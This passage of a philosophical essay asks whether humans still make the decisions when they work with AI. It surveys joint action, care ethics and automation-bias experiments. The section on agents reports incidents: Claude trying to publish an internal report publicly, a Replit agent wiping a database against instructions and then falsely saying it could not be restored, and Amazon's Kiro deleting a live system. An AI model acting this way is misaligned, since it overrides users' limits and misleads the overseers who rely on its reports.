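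They also argue against John Searle, who thought that mental states are biological phenomena, like digestion. They reply that living things may be only one kind of agent. After answering both objections, they propose a minimal kind of joint action in which the human and the machine have very unequal abilities.

The inequality concerns goals. An artificial system may know much better than its user how to achieve something, but Strasser and Wilby say it is "completely silent" about what is worth achieving. They acknowledge this is a problem, because Bratman requires both partners to intend the end. Two cooks making hollandaise sauce aren't collaborating if one of them is doing it at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby therefore suggest that people treat a machine partner as fully rational about means and not rational at all about ends.

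They based this on the AI systems of the time, whose goals came from designers or users. The booking agent in the earlier example sets itself intermediate goals, such as trying a second airline, but these still serve the goal the traveller gave it.

Under the proposal, the scoring system could help the bank decide whether to lend to this woman, which is a question about means if the end is to make sound loans. Only people could decide what makes a loan sound, because that is a question about ends. In practice the two questions are difficult to separate, because using the score already means defining a sound loan as one that gets repaid.

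Even if the scoring system takes part in a joint action, it may have no part in the decision. Two people can carry a sofa together after one of them alone decided where to put it. Berger and colleagues tested an arrangement that comes closer to a joint decision, in which a human and an AI judge each case separately. But it resembles a vote more than a collaboration, since neither needs any information about the other's involvement.

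### Shared autonomy and care

Parks (2025), in *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams*, approaches the question through the ethics of care, which holds that moral life begins with noticing and meeting particular people's needs. He agrees that humans and machines can share an action, but he thinks they share autonomy only if the machine's computing power is combined with human attentiveness and someone can be held to account.

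One of Parks's examples is QT, a small humanoid robot used in therapy for autistic children. The therapist writes the scenarios, stays in the room, and adjusts the robot's prompts if the child fidgets or looks away. Parks contrasts this with companion robots that companies sell to adults as always-available friends, often with nobody watching how the user is doing.

In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car had a safety driver and self-driving software, but neither did what the other depended on. Parks reports investigators' findings that the software detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact and then reclassified her several times. The system was designed not to brake in an emergency unless the safety driver intervened, and the driver wasn't paying enough attention. In Parks's view, nobody in this arrangement both noticed a vulnerable person and was ready to respond.

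He wants AI to work as a "care prosthesis", which strengthens people's ability to care for others without replacing the relationship. To test this, he imagines removing the AI and asks whether the caring interaction could continue, even if more slowly or less precisely. If it couldn't, the AI is close to being a substitute. For example, a loan officer's AI would fail this test if the officer had forgotten how to assess an applicant by hand.

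The test doesn't fit the metaphor very well. A woman with an artificial leg may be unable to walk without it, but nobody thinks the leg walks in her place. What matters is whether she decides where to go. Similarly, an officer might depend completely on software to read thousands of payment records and still exercise judgment about what they mean. Parks's other requirement, that someone must be able to explain, apologize and make amends, is more useful here because a person can meet it while depending on a machine.

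### Partners, teammates and tools

Researchers in robotics often call machines "partners" or "teammates". Schmidt and Loidolt think these words suggest more than the machines can offer. They distinguish four kinds of interaction.

| Kind of interaction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Coordination | Each side pursues its own goal and takes the other's activity into account, as when a robot vacuum cleaner keeps its distance from a cat |
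| Collaboration | Both work towards a goal that a human set, and humans have anticipated everything the machine might do |
| Cooperation | Both work towards a goal that a human set, but the machine may find solutions that nobody anticipated |
| Social partnership | Both are conscious and can treat each other as more than a means |

A scoring system that learned its own patterns from past loans would fall under cooperation. Schmidt and Loidolt accept it as a partner in a weak sense but reserve "team" for conscious agents. They point out that robotics researchers nearly always rely on accounts of joint action like Bratman's, because a program can represent goals and track what the other side is doing. On rival accounts, joint action requires a special "we" form of intention, a joint commitment, feelings towards one another, or the ability to perceive each other as conscious. Schmidt and Loidolt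 think each of these accounts captures something essential about how humans act together.

They make the same distinction about trust. Partners expect some goodwill from each other, so a person can betray a partner, while a machine can only be unreliable. An officer who trusts the software as he would a colleague may forget to ask how often it is wrong.

This is a good reason to avoid the word "teammate", but it doesn't rule out a machine sharing in a decision. A committee whose members feel no sense of "we" can still decide things. Schmidt and Loidolt's point about goals is a stronger objection. Even in cooperation, a human sets the goal, so the two sides don't decide everything together.

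Schmidt and Loidolt also describe an imaginary rover exploring an unknown planet. It runs on solar power, yet it keeps taking winding routes through the shade. The scientists on Earth start to steer it into the sun, receive a warning that the sunny route is worse, and let the rover carry on. Months later they discover energy fields in the sunlit area that would have drained its power. Schmidt and Loidolt use the story to show that a machine can contribute to human understanding without understanding anything itself.

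The story also shows that an apparently joint decision may be two separate ones. The rover's software decided which way to drive, and the scientists decided whether to overrule it, so we can explain what happened without a combined decider. The combination view is more convincing when the decision can't be split this way, as in the officer's long exchange with the language model.

### A collaboration with someone in charge

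Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that humans and robots can collaborate, but not as equals. He distinguishes several grades of agency. A robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket has basic agency. A more advanced agent also follows rules, and may do so under an authority who can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and respond by defending its behavior or changing it.

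Nyholm argues that automated cars and military robots have fairly sophisticated forms of agency but don't act independently, because humans "initiate, supervise, and manage" what the machines do. He therefore thinks ethicists should look at how responsibility works when some participants act under the authority of others. He also denies that unpredictability is enough to excuse the human, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on random numbers is responsible for the harm it does.

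This seems to restore the human as the principal decider, but it isn't always obvious which human is in charge. Nyholm describes two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man in the car, the company said the customer was "always in control and responsible". Yet both companies promised to improve their products, which the people in the cars could not do.

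The loan officer's position is similar. He didn't choose the goal and can't change the cut-off, though he may look like the supervisor. The bank's managers initiated the arrangement and manage it, and both the officer and the software work under them. Nyholm's proposal would then make the managers the principal deciders. But they decided on a procedure, so his proposal doesn't supply the decision about this applicant that the standard model requires.

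It may also be wrong to call this a collaboration. If the software can't commit itself to anything or recognize the officer as a partner, supervising it looks like operating a complicated instrument. The people in charge would be responsible for how they used it, as with any other tool. This is the instrument form of the standard model, except that supervising a process doesn't require a decision about each loan.

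### When the combination gets it wrong

The woman who scored 0.64 wants someone to explain why the bank refused her. If the officer and the scoring system decided together, it isn't clear whom she should ask. Latour would spread responsibility over all the actants, and Noller over the whole pattern of interaction. Strasser and Wilby suggest moral responsibility could be distributed within a limited domain, perhaps with less assigned to a person who can't predict the machine or keep up with it.

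If the software has a share of the responsibility and the shares have to add up to a whole, nobody can explain or apologize for the software's part of the refusal. If instead Kiener is right that one party's share doesn't reduce another's, the people involved still have to answer in full, and the applicant gains nothing from hearing that the software is responsible too. Strasser and Wilby suggest that liability insurance might help artificial systems meet their responsibilities, but insurance couldn't give her reasons for the refusal.

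Strasser and Wilby also mention a better comparison, a joint action between a parent and a child. If the child makes a fatal mistake, the parent may be the one who is morally responsible, even if the child contributed more to the outcome causally. Likewise, the scoring system's causal contribution to the refusal doesn't by itself give it a share of the responsibility or reduce the officer's.

A defender of the combination view might point to companies, which also act through many people and machines. Nyholm quotes the philosopher David Gunkel, who sees the distributed agency of corporations as a precedent for thinking about machines. But a company has money to pay for its mistakes and directors who can give reasons for its decisions. The officer and the score together have neither. Only the officer can speak for the pair, and he doesn't know that the system marked the applicant down for her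 postcode.

Some who describe action as shared still look for a person or an institution to answer for it. Parks requires a "flesh‑and‑blood agent or institution" to answer for every action that affects someone's life. *Behind the Paper* (2026), an essay introducing a framework for "co-agency" between humans and AI, proposes examining who takes the initiative, how far delegation extends, how people supervise it, and who bears responsibility. It warns that human accountability can weaken even when humans remain involved, because their roles blur.

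Calling the refusal a joint decision could blur those roles further if it let the officer blame the system and the vendor blame the officer. The applicant can avoid that argument by asking the bank, which chose to pair the officer with the score and owes her an answer whether or not the decision was joint.

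## Third rival view: much action follows no separate human decision

Both rival views so far assume that there was a decision about the loan, whether the AI output settled it or the officer and the software made it together. Other critics doubt that there is always a decision. People do many things intentionally without first deciding to do them, and an AI agent may take dozens of steps that its user never considered. If these critics are right, the standard model is wrong to put a decision before every action.

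### Acting without deciding first

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that an intentional action needs no earlier decision. In *Intention* (1957), she argued that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* illustrates this with a man drawing a robot. If someone asks why he is moving his pencil, he says he is drawing a robot. If they ask why he is drawing it, he says he wants to express his enthusiasm for human-AI interaction. His intention lies in this order of means and ends, whether or not he made up his mind beforehand.

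Anscombe also requires what she calls practical knowledge. The man must know what he is doing, and why, without observing himself. Someone who learns from a recording that he hums while he works wasn't humming intentionally. The loan officer who clicks "approve" easily meets this condition, because he knows that he is approving a loan and can say why, even if he never wondered whether to do it.

Davidson's followers would object that the reason the officer gives may not be the one that moved him. But critics of the standard model don't need to settle that dispute. Mele, who says that to decide is to form an intention, also accepts that people often act intentionally without deciding. *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary by Haggard, Mele and colleagues for researchers seeking grants to study free will, gives the example of unlocking your door when you get home. You do it intentionally, but you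 typically haven't chosen to, partly because you weren't uncertain about what to do. So even the standard theory of action doesn't require a decision before every act.

Certainty doesn't always rule out a choice, however. Haggard and colleagues allow that hungry people offered their favourite meal or a banana may be said to choose the meal, though they were never in doubt. Perhaps the officer who sees 0.72 chooses to approve in the same way. But the glossary also places actions governed by a rule, such as "Green means GO", somewhere between fully intentional actions and reflexes. An officer who treats 0.70 as a green light is doing something similar. The bank would see the same click whether he had chosen to approve or had followed the rule.

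### Continuous and proactive interaction

The sequence of human decision followed by action fits some kinds of technology better than others. In *Human-AI Interaction*, van Berkel, Skov and Kjeldskov (2021) distinguish intermittent, continuous and proactive interaction, and argue that research had concentrated on the intermittent kind.

In intermittent interaction, the person and the system take turns. A person asks her phone about the weather, the phone answers, and nothing else happens until she asks again. Van Berkel and colleagues connect this pattern with the seven-stage "action cycle" of the design researcher Donald Norman. In Norman's example, a reader notices that the light is fading and forms the goal of getting more light. She plans what to do, works out the steps and carries them out. Then she sees what has changed, interprets it, and compares it with what she wanted. The cycle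 breaks the instrument form of the standard model into stages, although an experienced person may go through them unconsciously.

In continuous interaction, software analyses a constant stream of input and responds while the person carries on. During a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor moves an endoscope through the patient's colon while an image-recognition system marks possible polyps on the video. Her hand is already moving when a marker appears, so she doesn't wait for a recommendation, decide and then begin. She can ignore the marker, or she may slow down or turn back as a cyclist does on seeing a pothole. Most of her movements need no decision in Mele's sense, though she does make one if she hesitates over a marked patch and then leaves it alone.

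In proactive interaction, the system acts without waiting for anyone. A home automation system could detect the fading light and turn up the lamp before the person reading thinks about it. Van Berkel and colleagues call her remaining role a "reaction cycle". She can change the result if she dislikes it, but she doesn't have to respond and may not even notice.

The lamp example is weaker than it looks. The system turned the lamp up, not the reader, so the example can't show that she acted without deciding. It shows only that a machine can serve a person's goals when nobody is deciding what to do. A defender of the standard model will say that she decided when she installed the system. That may be true of her, but a guest reading in the next chair made no such decision.

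### Working on the same canvas as an agent

People can also work at the same time as an AI agent. For *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Figma, a program in which several people can edit a design at once. In a first study, ten professional designers watched the agent build web pages step by step. They often saw something they wanted to change, but the agent couldn't tell their edits from its own and sometimes undid them. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening until the agent had finished. So people may take turns with AI partly because the software makes it hard to work simultaneously.

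Son and colleagues then built a second version, Cleo, which tracks the designer's edits separately and updates its plan if those edits conflict with the plan or suggest a new direction. Twelve designers made 255 requests. In 33.73 per cent of the resulting turns, the designers worked directly on the design while Cleo was still carrying out the request. Some finished a part that Cleo hadn't reached yet. Others corrected one element to show what they wanted, or copied a half-finished piece and developed it elsewhere.

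Watching the agent often made designers aware of preferences they hadn't considered. A designer might ask for a new section, see the agent lay it out, realize that the spacing is too loose, and tighten it herself. She decides what spacing she wants only after the agent has started carrying out her request.

One could still say that she made several small decisions instead of one large one. The day after the session, the researchers played designers clips of their own work and asked why they had acted as they did. The reasons the designers gave don't show that they had decided, because on Anscombe's account people can give reasons for anything they do intentionally, whether or not they decided first. The designers were also watching themselves on video, so some of their answers may have come from observation, and practical knowledge is supposed to be independent of observation.

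The study was small, and its software was built to encourage designers to work alongside the agent. Even so, they left the agent entirely alone in almost 30 per cent of turns. Working side by side is one way to depart from the standard model's order, but in this study, delegating a task and leaving the agent to do it was at least as common.

### A choice altered on the way to the button

On the standard model, moving a mouse to a button only carries out a decision. In *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (2021), Falandays, Spevack and colleagues tested whether the movement could change the decision.

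Eighty students at the University of California, Merced, heard 72 prompts. Half were moral statements, such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", which the researchers had chosen because students there were almost evenly divided on them. The rest were yes-or-no questions, such as whether bacteria can live in boiling water. After each prompt, two answers appeared in the top corners of the screen, and the student had unlimited time to move the cursor up from the bottom and click on one.

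For each prompt, the software picked one answer at random as the target. It multiplied any sideways mouse movement away from the target by 0.45 and left movement towards the target unchanged. A student who had already decided on the other answer should still have reached it, only a little later.

Students chose the target 51.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than chance. This is about one extra target answer per student over 72 prompts. The rate was 51.06 per cent for the moral statements and 51.9 per cent for the other questions, a difference too small to be meaningful. Several students thought the cursor was slow in general, but nobody reported that it was slower in one direction. Students were about equally confident whether or not they had chosen the target.

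Falandays and colleagues explain how this could happen with a drift-diffusion model, in which a preference builds up in small, partly random steps. Let x be the person's current preference, positive if she leans towards the target and negative if she leans towards the other answer. At each step,

x(next) = x(now) + A + W

where A is the steady pull of the answer she finds better and W is random noise. The cursor's position, m, follows her preference:

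m(next) = m(now) + d × x(now), if x is positive

m(next) = m(now) + 0.45 × d × x(now), if x is negative

Here d is a constant that sets the speed. The choice is complete when m reaches one of the answers, however strong x is at that point. Someone who leans away from the target therefore takes longer to reach an answer than someone who leans towards it, so noise has more time to reverse her preference before she clicks. This can happen even if she doesn't notice the slower cursor or mind the effort. In simulations with no initial preference and the same slowing, the choice ended at the target about 58 per cent of the time, but the effect shrank as one answer became clearly better.

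The researchers also describe an earlier experiment by Pärnamets and colleagues that used timing instead of movement. A computer tracked participants' eyes while they considered a moral question. It prompted them to answer once they had looked at a randomly chosen target option for at least 750 milliseconds and at the alternative for at least 250. Participants chose the target 58 per cent of the time, or 54 per cent including trials in which they didn't look at both options for long enough.

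The mouse effect is small and just reaches statistical significance. A defender of the standard model can also say that the click is the action, and that each student had settled on an answer by the time she clicked. This keeps the decision before the action, but the hand movement still helped form the decision it was supposed to carry out. Falandays and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that such decisions belong to the human and the machine together. Their result doesn't require that, since the student may be the only one deciding even if she is still deciding while her hand moves. A biased mouse also might not sway a trained loan officer with the bank's money at stake.

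### One instruction, many steps

With an AI agent, a single decision can come long before most of the action. The traveller who wants the cheapest flight to Lisbon gives one instruction. The agent may then search a dozen websites, compare fares, fill in her details and pay, and she chooses none of these steps individually.

A developer could restore the standard model's order by making the agent ask permission for each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's software-writing agent, did this by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. This doesn't prove that they approve without thinking, because most of the steps are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users are also willing to say no, since they reject 39 per cent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

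Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic published the results to promote an automated check that replaces most of these requests. Even so, someone who approves a dangerous command after approving fifty harmless ones has probably not considered whether to run it.

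Many users had already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

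Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving steps in advance to intervening when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users change from gates to switches. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the figures whether anyone was watching during the turns that nobody interrupted. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user could easily watch them. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

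The agent also leaves some decisions to the user. When it stops by itself, it most often does so to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of such stops). The user then has an open question to settle, as the standard model requires. The agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. But it can ask only about what its software identifies as uncertain, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures cover only one company's product, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping.

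### A plan that covers the steps

Defenders of the standard model can reply that nobody needs a new decision for each step. Bratman, whose account of joint action came up earlier, points out in his work on planning that people's plans are usually partial. Someone decides in March to visit Lisbon in May and leaves booking the flight until later. People also adopt general policies, which are intentions about a type of occasion. A woman who resolves to take the stairs at work doesn't have to decide again every morning. Haggard and colleagues similarly write that an intention to do something later may contain little or no detail about when and how.

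This reply works for routines that began with a decision, but many didn't. The officer who reviewed last year's loans and decided to stop overriding the score is following a policy. A colleague who drifted into approving everything above 0.70 approves the same files, but only out of habit.

Agents make policies easier to see. A user who clicks "don't ask again" has made a general decision about a type of command. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have done this or have used a mode that skips permission requests. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had also written rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules would permit practically anything. Users also reject plans more often than single steps, which helps the defenders because it suggests that people do much of their deciding about plans. But a plan also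 gives users more to disagree with than a routine command does.

In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) offer a version of the reply that starts from the system instead of its user, arguing that a system that appears to decide something is always acting on objectives, limits and options that people chose. If an agent deletes a database, people designed its training, gave it access and authorized its use. On this view, the agent's steps carry out earlier human decisions, much as meaningful human control lets people govern a system without deciding each case.

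### Two steps by the same agent

An incident at Anthropic shows how far this reply applies. Anthropic reports that Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when the upload failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do. Suppose the user had asked Claude to share the report with her team.

Her instruction covers the upload to the internal drive. She didn't have to think about which folder or command to use. If a colleague asked why the report was on the drive, she could say it was there for the team to read. Her decision to share the report explains the upload, even though she never considered the upload separately.

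Zhang and Varshney might object that she lacks practical knowledge of what the agent did. In their example, the man drawing the robot lets an AI tool shade its arm, and when asked why the arm looks like that, he can only say that the AI did it that way. They contrast him with a sailor hauling a rope in a storm, who may not know the whole plan but can defer to the captain, who does. They argue that no one can defer to an AI tool this way, because it isn't conscious and can't share a purpose.

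But the user is more like the captain than the sailor. The captain knows the ship is heading for harbour and is sailing it there, even though she doesn't watch every rope. In the same way, the user can be sharing her report without knowing every command. If so, the critics have little reason to object to this first step.

Publishing the report is different, because the user would have refused if anyone had asked her. Suppose the automated check had let it through. The agent would have had the access it needed, and publishing would have served the goal, since her team could have read the report on the public site. But if her manager had asked why she published an internal report, she would have said she didn't know she had. On Anscombe's account, that answer means she didn't publish it intentionally, and on Mele's, she never formed an intention to publish it.

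People chose the goal and the permissions, but permitting an action isn't the same as deciding on it. A homeowner who gives a plumber her key lets him into every room, but she hasn't decided that he will read her letters.

A defender could answer that the user planned, without saying so, to share the report only within the company. That is surely what she meant, and it describes her plan better than a goal plus a list of permissions does. But then her plan didn't cover publishing the report, and no human decided on that step. The appeal to plans therefore works only for steps that match what the user meant, and she may not discover a mismatch until after the AI has acted.

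Sometimes an agent does what a person has explicitly forbidden. Medsker and Virmani, drawing on press reports and an incident database, describe Jason Lemkin's 2025 test of a coding agent from the company Replit. Lemkin had told the agent not to touch live data, but it had the technical access to do so. It wiped a database with records of over 1,200 executives, then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Lemkin's general decision to use the agent didn't cover the deletion, because he had decided against it.

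This problem persists in newer models. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

A defender might trace such failures to whoever granted the access. Medsker and Virmani describe Amazon doing this in December 2025, after its coding agent Kiro set out to fix a fault in a tool that tracks customers' costs. Kiro deleted and rebuilt the whole live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Perhaps they should have been narrower, but having access to a system doesn't mean deciding to delete it. Nobody decided to delete this one, unless Kiro itself can decide things.

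## Does the human's decision still make the difference? The experiments

An AI agent can delete a database that nobody decided to delete, but the loan officer still sees every file before the bank acts. The standard model and the first rival view differ on how much difference he makes. On either view he'll follow a correct score, so to test them we need to see what he does with a wrong one. On the standard model, people with the authority to decide reach verdicts that respond to the case, so we'd expect the officer to refuse an applicant whose file clearly contradicts her high score. On the first rival view, his verdict follows the score, so we'd expect him to approve her. Those who think that human and machine decide together could accept either result.

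### Measuring influence

A direct way to measure the influence of advice is to ask for an answer twice. Steyvers and Kumar describe a design that decision scientists call the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers alone, sees the advice, and may then revise the answer. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

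Suppose the officer reads a file without the score and puts the chance of repayment at 60 per cent. He then sees the AI's estimate of 72 per cent and changes his own to 69. The weight of advice is (69 − 60) ÷ (72 − 60), or 0.75, because he moved three-quarters of the way towards the AI's figure. A weight of 0 would mean he kept his own estimate, and a weight of 1 that he adopted the AI's. If he had started at 72, the formula would have divided by zero, so it can't measure the influence of advice that matches someone's initial estimate.

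A large weight doesn't always change the decision. At 69 per cent, the officer is below the bank's cut-off of 70 and refuses the loan. With a weight of 0.9, he would have reached 70.8 and approved it. For yes-or-no decisions, counting how often people switch is therefore more useful than measuring the weight.

A bank that shows officers the score straight away has no first answers to compare with their final ones. It can count only how often they override the system, and a low override rate proves little about the AI's influence. Suppose an officer working alone would disagree with the AI in 20 of 100 cases, but disagrees in only 5 after seeing its output. The bank records an override rate of 5 per cent, but the output has eliminated at least 15 of the 20 disagreements, or 75 per cent. A colleague who would disagree in the same 5 cases with or without the output has the same override rate,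 even though the AI changed none of his decisions.

The 75 per cent doesn't show that the officer was wrong to change his mind, either. If the AI was right in 14 of those 15 cases, he did well to listen. To find out whether verdicts depend on the case, researchers need to know what people would have concluded without the advice and whether the advice was good. They can do this by deliberately giving some people bad advice and comparing their verdicts with those of people who don't receive it.

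### Biased advice about equal candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States who had screened fictional job applicants. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the five candidates were qualified. Their names and club memberships suggested that two of them were White and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. Since participants had to choose three people, they couldn't treat the two pairs equally in any one round, but a preference would show over many rounds.

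Participants first chose without AI. In three later rounds, they also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made these recommendations neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The results for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager, were as follows.

| Recommendations | How often they favoured White candidates | Estimated chance that participants chose mostly White candidates |
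|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Extreme bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Extreme bias against White candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the extreme bias only about one time in ten. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, even people who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than they were without AI.

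The design made the advice easy to follow, so this result supports the first rival view less strongly than it appears to. Wilson and colleagues had chosen work histories that other people rated as about equally good, which gave participants no reason to reject the recommendations. The AI also never recommended the fifth candidate, who was unqualified. Someone who would have rejected a bad recommendation could still have followed these ones, using them only to break ties. The participants weren't professional recruiters, and some weren't reading carefully. The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 rounds, or 15 per cent, because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate.

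Some philosophers think a human decision is hardest to replace when a choice is closely balanced. In this experiment, the files gave no reason to prefer either group, and the recommendations usually determined which group did better. This didn't require any participant to choose unreasonably. But an employer using such a system could end up interviewing mostly people of one race, even though a human had chosen each of them.

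### Wrong advice given to doctors

Medical cases provide a clearer test because the advice can be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

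The AI was simulated, and a real product that made so many mistakes might soon lose its users' trust. But the radiologists could see each mammogram and had the skill to rate about four in five correctly, and the wrong suggestions often kept them from using that skill. The experiment therefore measured automation bias, which the first rival view predicts.

More recent work suggests that doctors can still be misled by AI's errors even when they know about its weaknesses and can choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 per cent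 did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Doctors with the original recommendations named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors whose recommendations included planted errors. These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the harm in the three flawed ones. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the second group got only about 62 per cent of the flawed cases right, a serious drop of nearly 29 percentage points. On that estimate, doctors still reached the right diagnosis in most of the cases where the advice was wrong, though some may have done so only because they hadn't looked at the advice.

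The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice made them more accurate, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without help.

Doctors also sometimes follow AI too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 50 doctors in the United States. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources scored 74 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the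 doctors with access would have done much better if they had simply adopted its answers. However, they had a chatbot available rather than a finished recommendation, so they had to decide what to ask it and when.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), researchers working in real clinics tested whether software could tell from doctors' notes which consultations had involved a chatbot called PreA, and found that it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans, and concluded that the doctors weren't directly adopting the chatbot's assessments. This is reassuring, but a search for systematic differences could miss occasional cases where a doctor followed a bad assessment. It also can't distinguish doctors who ignored the chatbot from doctors who would have agreed with it anyway.

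### Moral advice with and without reasons

In 2023, Krügel and co-authors found that people tended to follow ChatGPT's advice on moral questions and underestimated how much it had influenced them. If bank officers also underestimate the influence of AI advice, a bank can't find out whether they decide for themselves just by asking them.

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of AI with pressure from other people. The 165 participants responded to 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without any advice. A second group joined a video call in which six actors, posing as participants, all gave the same answer. Two more groups heard a recording of a synthetic voice that they believed belonged to an AI system. One of these groups heard only an answer, and the other also heard a sentence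 or two of philosophical justification. In 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that went against common moral norms.

Venerina and colleagues measured conformity on a scale where lower numbers mean more conformity. People on the video call with a unanimous group scored 1.12, those who heard an AI give answers with reasons scored 1.23, and those who heard only the AI's answers scored 1.56. The difference between the first two scores wasn't statistically significant. An AI that gave reasons therefore seemed to influence people about as much as a unanimous group did, while an AI that gave none had much less influence.

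These numbers call for some caution because the paper's account of its scale is inconsistent. The scale measures how far people's answers were from "predicted" ones, and the paper treats closeness to the predictions as conformity. But it also states that the predictions came from the control group, whose answers the scripted advice contradicted, so taken literally, closeness would show independence from the advice. The interviews fit the researchers' interpretation better. Participants who heard only answers dismissed the AI as soulless or badly trained, while those who heard reasons often thought it knew moral norms well.

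If that interpretation is right, the results give the standard model some support. People mostly rejected a bare moral verdict but took reasons into account, as someone who is deciding should. Less encouragingly, a sentence or two of justification, which can sound plausible without being good, was enough to move them towards answers that most people would reject.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. On the video call, 56.15 per cent of spoken answers differed from the written ones, so many people had gone along with the group without agreeing. The figure was only 2.6 per cent for people who heard an AI give reasons, which suggests that those who followed it had changed their minds. One of them said in an interview, "I felt that the authorship was mine". That may have been true, but Krügel's participants were just as sure that their answers were their own.

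### A shorter menu that improved people's choices

In the previous experiments, people could reject the AI's advice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that took some options away. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game about a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. Players tried to save as much of the forest as possible by choosing one burning square to put out at each step. The fire then spread at random to some of the neighbouring squares.

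An AI agent trained on the game scored every burning square, and the software blocked players from choosing squares with low scores. With the scores adjusted to run from 0 to 1, a square stayed available if

score + small random boost ≥ best score − ε

The number ε (epsilon) controls how much choice the player has. Suppose four squares score 1, 0.95, 0.92 and 0. If ε is 0.1 and the random boost is negligible, the player can choose among the first three. If ε is 1, every square is available, and if ε is 0, usually only the highest-scoring one is. The boost makes the average result change smoothly with ε, which allowed the researchers to write an algorithm that finds a good ε by testing values across the whole range and then searching more closely around the best ones.

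At the best setting, around 0.1, players did 29.65 per cent better than people who had every option and 2.31 per cent better than the AI playing alone. The second result is small but matters more here. The AI alone always chose the square it rated highest, so players who did the same would only have matched it. Since they beat it, their choices among the remaining squares must have made a difference.

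The experiment therefore partly supports both sides. The software removed many of the players' options, and they could not override it. But they made useful decisions within those limits, and better ones than people with complete freedom did.

Filters can still do harm. If the AI had blocked the only good move in the game, the players couldn't have corrected it. And when a hiring system removes 950 applicants before a manager sees them, each applicant may have a claim to be considered, unlike a burning square in the game. Straitouri and colleagues point out that they tested only one toy game and that high-stakes uses would need attention to safety and fairness.

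### Deciding first, time and expertise

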